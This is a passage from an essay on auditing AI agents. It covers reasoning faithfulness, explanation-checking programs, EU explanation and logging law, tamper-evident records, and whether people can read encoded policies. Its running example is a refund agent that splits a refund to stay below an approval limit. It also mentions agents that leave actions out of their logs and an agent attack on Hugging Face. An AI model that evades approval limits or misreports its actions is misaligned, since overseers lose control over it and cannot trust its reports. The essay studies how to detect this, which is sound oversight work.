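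Those models lacked the long training in step-by-step reasoning that later became common, and such training might have changed the results. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by researchers at Anthropic, tested two models that had it. The researchers added hints to questions and looked at cases where the model changed its answer to match the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

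These models are now old, but newer models are not necessarily easier to read. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that monitorability (how well an observer can detect what a model is doing from its reasoning) had fallen in GPT-6 Astra.

Another difficulty is that the kind of reason an agent gives depends on who configured it. *Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models on dilemmas in which an assistant must reveal or conceal something, such as a secret a user is keeping from a partner. The models had to choose an action and give a reason. Two researchers classified a sample of the reasons without knowing which version of the model had written them.

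With neutral instructions, the standard version of Llama 3.2 gave reasons based on rules or professional limits in 40% of the sampled responses and on moral principles in another 40%. When the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) included an instruction to disregard norms, 85% of its reasons were about self-interest, such as protecting a reputation. When the system prompt stressed honesty and fairness, every sampled reason was based on moral principles, even those from a version that the researchers had trained to break norms.

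The sample has about 20 responses for each combination of model version and instructions, and the models wrote a single answer instead of carrying out a task. Nguyen and colleagues did not measure faithfulness either, and a new system prompt may change the real cause of an action along with the stated reason. But if an auditor reads only the rationale for order 52, and it is full of concern for the customer, that concern may only repeat the shop's instructions.

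Sometimes investigators have little evidence of why an agent acted beyond what it wrote. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in August 2026, it had to infer the agents' motive from their messages and reasoning.

### Checking claims instead of motives

A shop can also check only the parts of a rationale that it can compare with its own records, without trying to learn the agent's motive. Zhu and Wang (2026) propose such a check in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*. Before each tool call, the agent fills in a form stating what the user asked for, which tool it has selected, which policy rule applies, what effect the call will have, how risky the call is, and which untrusted texts are among its inputs. A program outside the model compares these claims with the server's own records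 and returns one of three results: allow, review or deny. It denies the call if there is a contradiction on an important point, and sends it to a person for review if a claim is missing or uncertain. A good explanation cannot give the agent extra permission, because the program follows the strictest applicable control.

For an amount of money, the test is a pair of inequalities:

actual amount ≤ amount the agent claims ≤ amount the user's request covers

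Suppose the customer asked for all her money back, so the request covers 240 euros. For each payment on order 52, the agent claims it will refund 120 euros, and it does. The test is 120 ≤ 120 ≤ 240, so both payments pass. If the agent had claimed 80 euros and paid 120, the program would have denied the call.

The program would also detect if the agent failed to declare the customer's message as an untrusted input. It would not determine whether the message had influenced the agent, since Zhu and Wang treat the agent's own statement about influence as advisory. It also would not check the sentence about the two cards, which belongs in a free-text summary that does not affect the verdict. The auditor would know that a set of claims was true, but still not know why the agent split the refund. Zhu and Wang write that the method's value "is not to reveal why a model reasoned as it did".

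They tested the program on 136 scenarios that they wrote themselves, 96 of which contained a serious contradiction between claim and record. The full set of checks denied all 96. A weaker version, which accepted any non-empty justification and otherwise relied on the review already required for high-risk tools, allowed 60 of them. The correct answers were determined by the program's specification, so these results show that the program follows that specification. They also show that a firm gets little protection from merely requiring the agent to give a reason.

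Getting models to fill in the form proved harder. In a trial with four models, two produced the expected result on every first attempt and one on 7 of 24. Returning error messages and asking for corrections did not help overall. Eight attempts that had produced the expected result then failed, while three that had failed then produced it, though at least four of the eight failed because the hosting service returned no answer. No auditors or other human readers took part in the tests. Both researchers belong to Accentrust, which maintains related software, and they declare this as a potential competing interest.

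### What European law counts as an explanation

Courts and legislators have had to decide what explanation a person may demand. The leading European case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract that would have cost 10 euros a month. Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically assessed the customer's credit and found it insufficient. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and an Austrian court asked what Dun & Bradstreet had to provide.

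In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-203/22 that a company using automated credit assessment must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person assessed can understand which of their data it used and how. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), handing over an algorithm is not enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible. It may be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. If the company believes the information contains trade secrets, it must give them to the supervisory authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

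*CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, a commentary by the law firm A&O Shearman, notes that in paragraph 59 the Court also rejects a "detailed step-by-step description" of the automated decision as insufficiently concise and intelligible. This matters for encoded policies because a derivation is a step-by-step description. The derivation for the 240-euro coffee machine fits in two plain sentences, which might well satisfy the Court. A printout of forty Datalog rules with the facts that matched them probably would not.

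With an encoded policy, the shop can rerun a rule on changed facts and tell a customer who wrote on day 31 that it would have paid if she had written on day 30. This works only if the engine made the decision. If the agent reads her message and replies that the shop can't help without calling any tool, the engine returns no verdict. The shop then has no derivation to put into plain words, because the procedure "actually applied" was whatever happened in the language model.

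A refused refund may not be serious enough for the GDPR rule to apply, or for Article 86 of the EU AI Act, which creates a separate right to an explanation. As reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, Article 86 covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of high-risk AI systems listed in Annex III of the Act, with one category excepted. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person who considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Annex III covers areas such as employment, education and access to essential services, so an ordinary refund agent would probably fall outside it, while an agent that screens job applicants could fall within it.

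On a plain reading of the amended Act, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the general date of application, which amendments in July 2026 left in place. For Annex III systems, the amended *Article 113* delays only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, to 2 December 2027, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. However, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, a commentary by the privacy think tank FPF, notes that the delayed sections include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk. It is therefore unclear how much use anyone can make of Article 86 before December 2027.

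Neither law requires a firm to explain how a language model works inside. Article 86 requires an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. For a rejected job application, a derivation could supply some of the main elements, such as a missing licence. But if an agent had read and ranked the applications before any rule applied, the derivation would leave out most of the AI system's role.

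### Holding people to the reasons they give

Defenders of premise 1 can reply that this standard is stricter than the one anyone applies to people. A manager who finds that a clerk has split a refund asks the clerk why, rather than examining the clerk's brain.

Nguyen and colleagues develop this objection by drawing on Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration. Bovens defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor, which can ask questions and pass judgment. The forum judges the account it receives, not processes that nobody can observe. Nguyen and colleagues propose treating an AI system as a "proxy actor" and its rationale as testimony, without claiming that the system is a moral agent. Even if a model makes up its reason afterwards, they argue, the reason reveals which norms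 the model tends to appeal to, and an auditor can trace those norms back to the training data or the system prompt.

The objection is right that an auditor doesn't need an account of brain states. An auditor of order 52 doesn't need a description of every calculation in the model either, and she wouldn't understand one. But the objection overlooks that a clerk's answer is valuable largely because she is accountable for it. If she gives the two cards as her reason and the record shows only one, she may lose her job, and she knows this when she answers. She can also be expected to apply the same reason next time. An agent's rationale doesn't bind anyone in this way, and the Llama results show that an operator can change the kind of reason the agent gives by editing the system prompt.

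Auditors don't simply take a clerk's word for why she did something either. Splitting a payment to stay below an approval limit is a familiar form of misconduct, and an auditor who suspects it infers the motive from the clerk's conduct, by looking for a pattern in other payments, reading her emails and asking her colleagues. An auditor can do much of this with an agent too, and can also run the same situation again with one detail changed, which is impossible with a clerk.

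Treating rationales as testimony is also risky, as Nguyen and colleagues themselves point out. In their main test, 8% of the standard Llama model's answers broke the relevant norm but gave a rule that fitted the chosen action. In the version trained to break norms, the share was 63%. They argue that a vague or contradictory excuse at least alerts the forum, whereas a coherent one is harder to contest and more likely to seem authoritative. The exact shares are somewhat uncertain, because language models did the scoring and two of them agreed only weakly on whether the stated rule matched the action. But the concern does not depend on those numbers, because a fluent paragraph about two cards would reassure many auditors who had not looked up how the customer paid.

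A stronger version of the objection puts the shop in the clerk's place. The shop chose the agent, wrote the rules and gave the agent access to the money, so the shop has to answer to the auditor. On this view, the shop can account for each 120-euro payment by showing that it was within the limits the shop had set. That is a fair answer if the auditor is checking whether the payments were authorized. If she is checking whether the limits work, the shop also has to know whether its agent is avoiding them, which it can't learn from two valid derivations.

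### Where premise 1 holds

Premise 1 is strongest when the engine blocks an action. When the agent first tried to refund the coffee machine without approval, the payment failed because the engine derived a denial. The derivation both justifies the shop's refusal to pay and explains what caused it, leaving unexplained only why the agent tried to make the refund.

The payment needed an "allow" verdict to go ahead, but the policy engine did not propose the payment, choose the amount or decide to pay twice. The more the rules leave to the agent, the less the derivation of a verdict explains about the agent's action. Where an encoded procedure fixes each step in advance, that procedure explains most of what happened, except for the steps that depend on a language model's judgement.

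The premise also holds for auditors who want to know only whether the agent acted within its authority, as many do when they check routine payments. It fails for auditors who are investigating fraud, manipulation or a malfunction, or who see a pattern across payments that no single verdict covers. For order 52, such an auditor needs to know what the customer wrote, how the customer paid, whether the agent had read about the limit, and whether it had first tried to refund 240 euros.

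## What an auditor needs on record

Even if an auditor never finds out why the agent split the refund on order 52, she can establish that the shop paid 240 euros on that one order and that no manager approved the total. She can then ask the shop to answer for it. To do this, she needs a complete and trustworthy audit record, which premise 2 assumes she has.

### Reviewable and explainable

English public authorities have no general duty to give reasons for their decisions, but a court can still review a decision without knowing why the official made it. The judge asks whether the authority considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, had its facts right, and made the decision itself. She seldom asks whether the outcome was right. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) applies this approach to automated decisions in both the public and the private sector.

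Cobbe and colleagues call a system reviewable if the organisation keeps the technical and organisational records that people need to assess the system's decisions. These records start well before any decision is made. For the refund agent, they would include the shop's reason for choosing a limit of 200 euros, the tests its coder ran, and the log of refunds. An explanation of the language model would cover only one part of the decision-making process, and Cobbe and colleagues point out that the problem often lies in another part, such as a bad assumption in the design.

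An auditor can review a decision even when nobody knows the motive behind it. In the coffee machine case, the auditor can check every fact in the derivation without knowing why the agent offered a refund instead of a repair.

An explanation can also be faithful even when an auditor can't verify the approval it cites. Suppose Weber approves a 300-euro refund by phone, a colleague types this into the agent's chat, and the agent pays for that reason. If the agent then says so, its explanation is faithful. But if nobody made a record of the call, an auditor can't check whether Weber agreed to 300 euros, or to any refund.

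### The parts of an audit verdict

Nian and colleagues work out what a record must contain by starting from the verdict an auditor has to deliver. They write it as five parts:

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action, c is its context, ν is the finding that the action complied with a stated policy or violated it, r is whoever was responsible, and σ is the protection of the record against changes. Each part sets a condition:

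- Action recoverability (s): the auditor can reconstruct what the agent did, including details such as the order number and the amount.
- Lifecycle coverage (c): the record includes the stages around the action, such as blocked attempts, retries and approvals.
- Policy checkability (ν): the record contains every detail that the policy tests.
- Responsibility attribution (r): the auditor can trace the action back from the tool, through any agents that delegated the task, to the person who started it.
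- Evidence integrity (σ): nobody can alter the record without leaving a trace.

A record can meet only some of these conditions. Without lifecycle coverage, the log for the coffee machine might contain the approved refund but not the blocked attempt before it. An auditor could not tell whether the agent had asked Weber first or only after being blocked.

Nian and colleagues use two measures of action recoverability. The first is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, and the second is the average share of necessary details recorded for each of those actions. Suppose the shop logs all 1,000 of its March refunds, and each refund has four necessary details: the order, the recipient, the time and the amount. If the log format leaves out the amount, the shop scores 100% on the first measure and 75% on the second, but the auditor cannot use the log to check any refund against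 the 200-euro limit in clause (b).

They grade integrity on a scale from 0 to 3. At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At level 1, the log accepts only additions. At level 2, each entry also includes a hash of the entry before it. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data. It changes if the data change, so an altered entry no longer matches the hash stored in the next one. At level 3, the system also signs entries digitally, and an outsider can verify them without trusting the system. The protection has to be in place from the start, because if the shop signs its March log in June, the signature cannot rule out changes made in April.

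### Undecidable from the record

A policy engine treats an approval as not given if it has no record of one. An auditor who reasoned the same way months later might accuse the shop of a violation when the approval had been given and only the record was missing.

Nian and colleagues therefore give an audit three possible outcomes for each policy: comply, violate, and undecidable from the record. A policy is undecidable when the surviving evidence fits both compliance and violation, so more time or skill would not help the auditor decide. Evidence from outside the record may still settle the question. For example, the auditor could ask the shop's bank for the missing refund amounts.

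The paper's analysis covers only policies that a program can check, such as a rule that a certain tool requires prior approval. It calls these structural policies. Clause (c), on misuse, would fall outside the analysis. The paper proves that if a detail required by a structural policy is missing from the record of every step that bears on that policy, an auditor cannot decide from the record whether the policy was followed.

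Nian and colleagues concede that the result is not deep, but in practice it means that if a log format has no place for approvals, auditors cannot check any rule about approvals, however many entries the log has. Before the agent starts work, an organisation that encodes its policies could therefore list the predicates in each rule and make sure that the log stores the facts behind them.

The proposition is a little too strict, because a log without approvals can still settle some cases. A refund of 150 euros, for example, complies with clause (b) whether or not anyone approved it. The proposition also doesn't guarantee that an auditor can decide every case when "approval" is a member of R. It counts as a member even if the log contains an approval for order 31 but lacks one for order 44, and the auditor can then decide only one of the two cases.

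### Missing records and affordable ones

Nian and colleagues have only indirect evidence of how often real agents' records fall short. They cite a security scan of code from six open-source agent projects, which produced 617 findings. The scanner rated 269 of them critical, and 64% concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it. They argue that a project without basic security is unlikely to produce trustworthy records.

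That is plausible, but the scanner checked for security weaknesses and did not measure what the projects log. Some of the findings may also be false positives. When the team ran a later version of the scanner on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, an automatic filter marked 615 of 680 findings as probable false positives, mostly because they concerned privileges that OpenClaw grants on purpose.

The team has more direct evidence that keeping good records adds little delay. Aegis, a program by members of the same team, checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained entry about it. Across 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so a firm can't plausibly cite the delay as a reason for not keeping records. Aegis also blocked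 all 48 attacks that the team had selected and raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. However, no auditor tried to reach a verdict from its entries, which identify the component that made a call but not the full chain of agents behind it.

Nian and colleagues also tested what an investigator can recover after the logs are gone. Their method gives each agent's text a faint statistical pattern that someone with the key can use to work out which agent wrote which passage. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed between 82% and 87% of tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent. In a test that removed all agent identifiers, attribution at the level of whole agents was only 21.5% to 24.5%, though rival methods reached at most 4.2%. A shop that had installed the method in advance might learn which of its agents had promised a customer a refund, but not whether a manager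 had approved the refund. Nian and colleagues say that this kind of recovery can neither check policies nor repair an altered record.

The same research group built all three tools and has not yet fully audited a deployed system. The experiments make it plausible that a firm could keep adequate records, but they provide little evidence of how many firms do.

### From one refund to a claim about all of them

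Auditors rarely examine only one action. Kyndryl promises to log every action and decision by every agent, but nobody can test that promise as stated because it doesn't specify a period, the records that would prove it, or who writes those records.

Zhao and colleagues call a claim about an agent auditable when it specifies four things in advance: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" is not auditable because it specifies none of these. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records.

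For claims that every action in a certain set complied with a policy, they propose this rule:

- The claim is contradicted if the records establish that at least one action in the set violated the policy. If the violation consists of something missing, such as an approval, the record that should contain it must be complete for that period.
- The claim is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every action in the set, and each one complied.
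- Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor reports which record is missing.

Much of this comes from ordinary assurance work. ISAE 3000 is the international standard for assurance engagements other than audits and reviews of historical financial information. Zhao and colleagues explain that it requires an accountant to ask, before accepting a job, whether the criteria are suitable and whether she can obtain the evidence for a conclusion. ISA 315, a standard for audits of financial statements, distinguishes occurrence from completeness. For the shop, occurrence means that every refund in the log happened, and completeness means that every refund that happened is in the log. An auditor would test occurrence by picking refunds from the log and looking for them on the bank statement. She would test completeness by starting with the bank statement and looking for each refund in the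 log.

Zhao and colleagues leave out materiality, sampling and the auditor's independence, all of which matter in professional practice. An accountant often tests only a sample and may accept small errors if they would not mislead anyone who relies on the accounts. Under the rule for agents, one unapproved refund among 10,000 contradicts the claim that every refund was approved. That is a reasonable reading of "every", but a shop that wanted a verdict more like an accountant's would have to make a weaker claim, such as that unapproved refunds made up less than 0.1% of the total.

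### The March emails

Zhao and colleagues demonstrate their method on a case they constructed for teaching, without running an agent. In the case, a firm uses an agent that summarises documents and emails them. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". Its policy P-7 requires each external email with an attachment to be covered by a grant, a permission issued by an authorisation server. The grant must specify the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email.

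The auditor narrows the firm's statement to the claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of P-7. Three records are relevant to this claim. The agent writes its own log, the authorisation server logs the grants, and the mail gateway, which every external email has to pass through, logs deliveries and computes the hash of each attachment. Zhao and colleagues then work through five states of the evidence.

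In state A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which allows the agent to email any domain and includes an approval step. The configuration shows what the agent could do but does not record the emails it sent, so the auditor cannot tell whether the claim about March is true.

In state B, the auditor examines email tx-19. The authorisation server logged at 10:02:11 that a user, Alvarez, had approved a grant for this recipient and attachment. The gateway logged the delivery four seconds later, with the same recipient and hash, and the agent's log matches both. Because the records of three separate writers match, she can conclude that the email complied. She still can't support the claim about March until she has matched every other delivery.

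State C concerns tx-23, which the agent sent to a press address on 6 March. The agent's log contains a confirmation by Alvarez in the chat window but doesn't mention a grant. The server's log is complete for the relevant period and contains no grant covering the email. So tx-23 violated P-7, and this single email contradicts the claim about March.

In state D, the agent's entry for tx-31 also refers to no grant, and it lacks the identifier that would link it to other records. But the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. There may have been a grant, so the email is undecidable, and the auditor would be wrong to report a violation. The absence of a grant counts against the firm in state C only because the server's log is complete there.

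In state E, the agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and both checks pass. The log contains three emails, but the gateway logged four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypassed its log, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. No grant matches the email. However, P-7 in this claim covers only what the agent sent, so whether the email complies is undecidable until the auditor finds out who sent it.

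A firm with something to hide would rather be in state D than in state C, because without the server's log the auditor can't tell whether a violation occurred. Zhao and colleagues address this by telling auditors to report a lost log as a separate failure. They leave open who should bear the uncertainty when a record lacks the necessary information. A regulator could place that burden on the firm, much as tax authorities disallow an expense without a receipt, but the auditor would then be penalising poor record-keeping without establishing that anyone broke P-7.

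### Why a signed log is not enough

State E raises a general problem. Suppose an agent's log contains two emails, a and b, both with valid grants. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent a third, c, without a grant and left it out of the log. The log is identical in both cases, but the claim that every email had a grant is true only in the first. An auditor who reads only the log has to give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong if the agent sent c, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable".

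Zhao and colleagues use this argument to prove that auditors need three kinds of evidence to support such a claim. Their proofs assume that the agent and the team running it may omit actions from their log but don't invent any, and that independent writers accurately record what passes through their systems.

The auditor needs coverage, meaning evidence that rules out an unrecorded violation. One way to get it is to have someone other than the audited team record every action. If an independent gateway logs c, the auditor can tell the two histories apart.

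The auditor also needs independent evidence of authorisation, tied to the details of each action. If only the agent's team records approvals, she can't tell from the log whether a person approved an email.

Finally, the auditor needs to test completeness separately from integrity. The agent never wrote an entry for c, and a signature protects only the entries in a log, so the signed log passes every check. Zhao and colleagues cite *Hearsay*, a 2026 preprint in which experimenters planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's surrounding software keeps about itself. A hash chain over that log revealed none of them, while a log kept outside the software revealed all 28.

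These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. A gateway's log proves little if an agent can send emails by another route.

This limits what an encoded policy can contribute to the record. A policy engine runs outside the language model and can write its own log of verdicts, which protects against an agent that omits or misreports its actions. But if the shop's agent team also runs the engine, the log belongs to the audited party, and it contains only the calls that the engine intercepted. The bank's statement would be a better second record of refunds. In the case of the March emails, the authorisation server and gateway are independent of the agent's team, which may satisfy an internal auditor. But they belong to the same firm as the agent, so a regulator who distrusts the whole firm would want a record from outside it.

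### When "a person approved it" is not enough

The confirmation for tx-23 is an example of an approval that is logged but can't be proven. The entry shows that the chat window recorded a confirmation under Alvarez's account, but the agent's own interface wrote the entry, and no record from another source supports it. P-7 also requires the confirmation to be tied to a grant for that recipient and attachment, and this one isn't.

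Zhao and colleagues find the same distinction in a draft internet standard for AI agents' identities, which states that confirmations in an interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization". But the verdict on tx-23 comes from P-7, and the email might have complied with a policy that accepted any confirmation in the chat.

To tie an approval to an action, the record must include the details that determine the action's effect. In the Datalog version of clause (b), Weber's approval includes the order and the amount, so the agent can't use it for a larger refund, but it doesn't include the account that receives the money. If the agent sent 240 euros to a stranger's account, the engine would still derive that Weber had approved the refund, and the log wouldn't show whether she had approved that recipient. Similarly, the draft standard's minimum audit fields include the action the agent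 requested but not details such as the recipient.

A well-made grant would close this gap, but it would not show whether the approver understood the request or had even read it. Someone who sees 50 approval requests a day may click through all of them. Zhao and colleagues prefer that a person approve a defined batch, such as several documents for one recipient, because asking about every action may encourage people to rely on the agent without thinking. A firm can collect indirect evidence of whether approvers review requests, such as how long they take and how often they refuse. If Weber approved 400 refunds in a row within two seconds each, an auditor would have good reason to doubt that she had reviewed them.

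### What European law requires on record

Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after the sale, and to monitoring by the deployer (the organisation using the system) during operation. The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

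The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on that output), and override or stop the system. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

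Both articles will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I, as the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms. The July 2026 amendments postponed the Annex III date from 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. Like Article 86, both articles probably won't cover the shop's refund agent.

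Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. *Article 19* sets this duty for providers, and the European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the equivalent for deployers. Six months may be too short, because an auditor who looks into a rejected job application ten months later might find that the firm deleted its logs after the minimum period.

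The Act leaves most of the auditor's questions open. Article 12 doesn't specify which details a log must contain for a given policy, require an independent writer for the record, or mention protection against tampering. A firm could log every tool call and still leave out the approvals. Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them, but the design doesn't show that anyone did so in a particular case. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, treats an organisation chart as insufficient evidence. It proposes a named reviewer, the reviewer's authority, what triggers an intervention, where a problem goes next, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

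*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* goes further and argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls do not satisfy Article 12 when people and AI systems work together. It proposes that firms also record when authority passes between a person and a system, when a person checks the work, and who is responsible for the final decision. This is one interpretation of Article 12, which mentions none of these items outside its rules for biometric systems, but the added records would give an auditor some of the evidence that a bare confirmation lacks.

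### Would full transcripts do as well?

A firm might avoid this planning by storing every prompt, message, document, tool call and result. There is a good reason to do so. With a structured log, an auditor can answer only the questions its designer foresaw, and cannot recover details that nobody recorded. For order 52, the auditor needs the customer's message and the instructions that the agent had read, but a log designed around clause (b) would not contain either of them.

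But a transcript is still the agent's own account. It might include a message saying that Weber had agreed to a refund, but no proof that she sent it or that she was a manager that day. It also omits any payment the agent made through a channel the transcript doesn't cover. Nian and colleagues similarly point out that monitoring dashboards can display every prompt and tool name and still lack approvals, callers' identities and protection against changes.

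Cobbe and colleagues also warn that too much information can make a process harder to understand, whether a firm overloads its auditors deliberately or fails to think about what they need. A regulator who asks about large refunds and receives a million pages of conversation still has to find the relevant cases. A program that searches for them needs the same structured details that the firm had hoped to do without.

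Full transcripts also capture far more personal information than most audits require. A customer who asks for a hardship exception may describe her illness, her debts and her family. Under the GDPR's data minimisation principle, organisations should limit personal data to what their purpose requires. The shop would therefore have trouble justifying storing all this permanently to prove that it kept to a 200-euro limit. Cobbe and colleagues also point to the risk of surveillance, which extends to employees such as Weber because the log would contain every approval they give.

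Nian and colleagues suggest recording selectively, redacting or encrypting sensitive text, and keeping hashes in place of originals. They acknowledge that they haven't established which of these methods preserve enough evidence for an audit. The shop could, for instance, delete a customer's message after six months and keep only its hash. If the customer later produced her own copy, an auditor could confirm that it was the message the agent had received. If nobody had a copy, the auditor could not tell from the hash whether the message had contained an instruction to split the refund.

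## Whether people can read encoded rules

Premise 3 assumes that the auditor can read the shop's log and the version of the policy that was in force, once the shop has handed them over. Experiments suggest that people find it much harder to notice a mistake in a rule than to restate it. Most of these experiments used temporal logic, a family of formal languages that engineers use to specify what hardware and robots must do over time.

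### Restating a rule

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how people read and write linear temporal logic. The project began after two of them attended a talk on robot planning and noticed a mistake in the speaker's introduction to the logic that he and the rest of the audience had missed.

They gave formulas to students in an applied logic course and to 29 researchers who had used the logic before. The formulas described a panel of coloured lights that changes from one state to the next. One of them was:

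```
Red => after(after(after(Red)))
```

The arrow means "if … then", and each `after` moves one state ahead. The formula therefore requires that if the red light is on in the first state, it is on in the fourth. Several students and researchers took it to mean that *whenever* the red light is on, it is on again three states later. That rule would need an `always` around the whole formula. A sequence in which the light is on only in states 1 and 4 satisfies the formula but breaks the rule they had in mind, because the light is on in state 4 and off in state 7.

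A class of 57 students got 23% of their translations of formulas into English wrong, and the researchers got 15% wrong. Writing formulas was harder, with error rates of 47% for the students and 28% for the researchers. The students did better when they only had to judge whether a particular sequence satisfied a formula, with about one in eight answers showing a misconception.

These are short formulas about coloured lights. An auditor who misread rules at the researchers' rate would misunderstand six rules in a policy of 40.

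### Noticing what a rule lets through

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, gave 62 participants a task closer to an auditor's. Participants saw a map for a game of capture the flag and a specification, a set of formal constraints on how the blue player may move. To win, blue had to bring the flag home and keep away from the red players, who stood still. Participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win. They could answer that the specification was valid, meaning every such plan would win, that no plan could satisfy it, or that it allowed a plan in which blue lost.

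Suppose a specification requires blue to be at the flag at some step from 0 to 20, and at home at some step from 0 to 40. Many plans that satisfy it win the game. But if blue starts at home, it meets the second requirement at step 0, so a plan in which it takes the flag and never comes back also satisfies the specification. Someone who looks for a winning plan will soon find one and may call the specification valid.

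Participants judged 30 specifications each and got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would give about 33%, but half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have given about 50%.

Participants usually judged valid specifications correctly but were usually wrong about those that let blue lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped checking once they found one winning plan, and that people find it easier to confirm a statement than to refute it. This tendency is a problem for auditors, whose job is to find faults.

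Unfamiliar symbols can't explain most of this. Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees. They preferred the English but were not significantly more accurate with it. Experience with formal methods correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.28), and the 13 most experienced participants were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

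A follow-up from the same laboratory, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tested whether people do better if they have to work through examples. Each of the 55 participants received ten specifications for a similar game. One group only gave answers. Two other groups also had to draw routes on the map to support their answers, either three winning routes for "valid" or one losing route for "invalid". For one of these two groups, software also checked that each route satisfied the specification.

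Average accuracy was 62% for people who simply answered, 66% for those who drew routes, and 67% for those who also had the software's feedback. The differences were not statistically significant, although drawing routes roughly doubled the time people took. The overall average was 65%, compared with 45% in the earlier study, but there were only two possible answers this time, so random guessing would have scored about 50%.

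Both experiments gave participants a single session with an unfamiliar game, and many had never seen formal logic. An auditor would know her field and have more time. Hurley and colleagues suggest that lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants might do better than logicians because they have practice in finding cases that satisfy a rule but defeat its purpose. That is plausible, but neither experiment tested it.

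### Tables, definitions and hierarchies

Layout may still matter. In a small study of aerospace specifications, Zimmerman, Lundqvist and Leveson, in *Investigating the Readability of State-Based Formal Requirements Specification Languages*, gave 12 graduate students several equivalent versions of the same specifications. Half of the students were computer scientists and half were aerospace engineers. Nine of the 12 found conditions easiest to read in a table, and seven ranked logical formulas last. The shop's clause (b) would look like this in their preferred format:

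| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The amount is above 200 euros | false | true |
| A manager approved this amount for this order beforehand | either | true |

The policy allows a refund if all the entries in at least one column fit it.

The second row is simple only because it leaves out how the shop defines approval. In the Datalog version, `Approved` has a separate rule, which an auditor has to find and read. Zimmerman and colleagues call such a named block of logic a macro. In their study, 11 of the 12 students chose to answer questions from the version without macros, and students complained about turning pages to follow the definitions. But 11 also found the version with macros easier to edit, so macros may suit people who write policies better than people who audit them.

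The most worrying result involved hierarchical specifications, in which a rule for a group of states is written once and applies to every state in the group. All 12 students said the hierarchical version was easier to read than a flat list, yet half of them misread it without noticing, and they did not make the same errors with the flat list. Similarly, a shop might write one prohibition for all its agents and keep each agent's permissions in a separate file. An auditor who opened only the refund agent's file could easily forget the prohibition.

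These results are preliminary, as Zimmerman and colleagues say, because the study had 12 participants. But the results are a reason not to rely on readers' own reports of what they find readable.

### From temporal logic to refund rules

There appear to be no published experiments on how accurately people, including auditors, read policies written in Cedar, Rego or Datalog. AWS's remark that auditors without a technical background can understand its Cedar example is therefore untested. Such untested claims are common. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal logic as interpretable, none of which had checked this with human readers.

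Access rules are probably easier to restate than temporal logic. Clause (b) tests one request at a time, so a reader can tell whether it allows a 240-euro refund by comparing two numbers and checking for an approval, without having to imagine a sequence of states. I would not assume this holds for everything in an agent's policy.

The difficulty returns when a rule depends on earlier events, as some of FORGE's do, or when the auditor asks what a rule permits. To notice that clause (b) permits the split refund on order 52, she has to imagine a sequence of requests that nobody has shown her.

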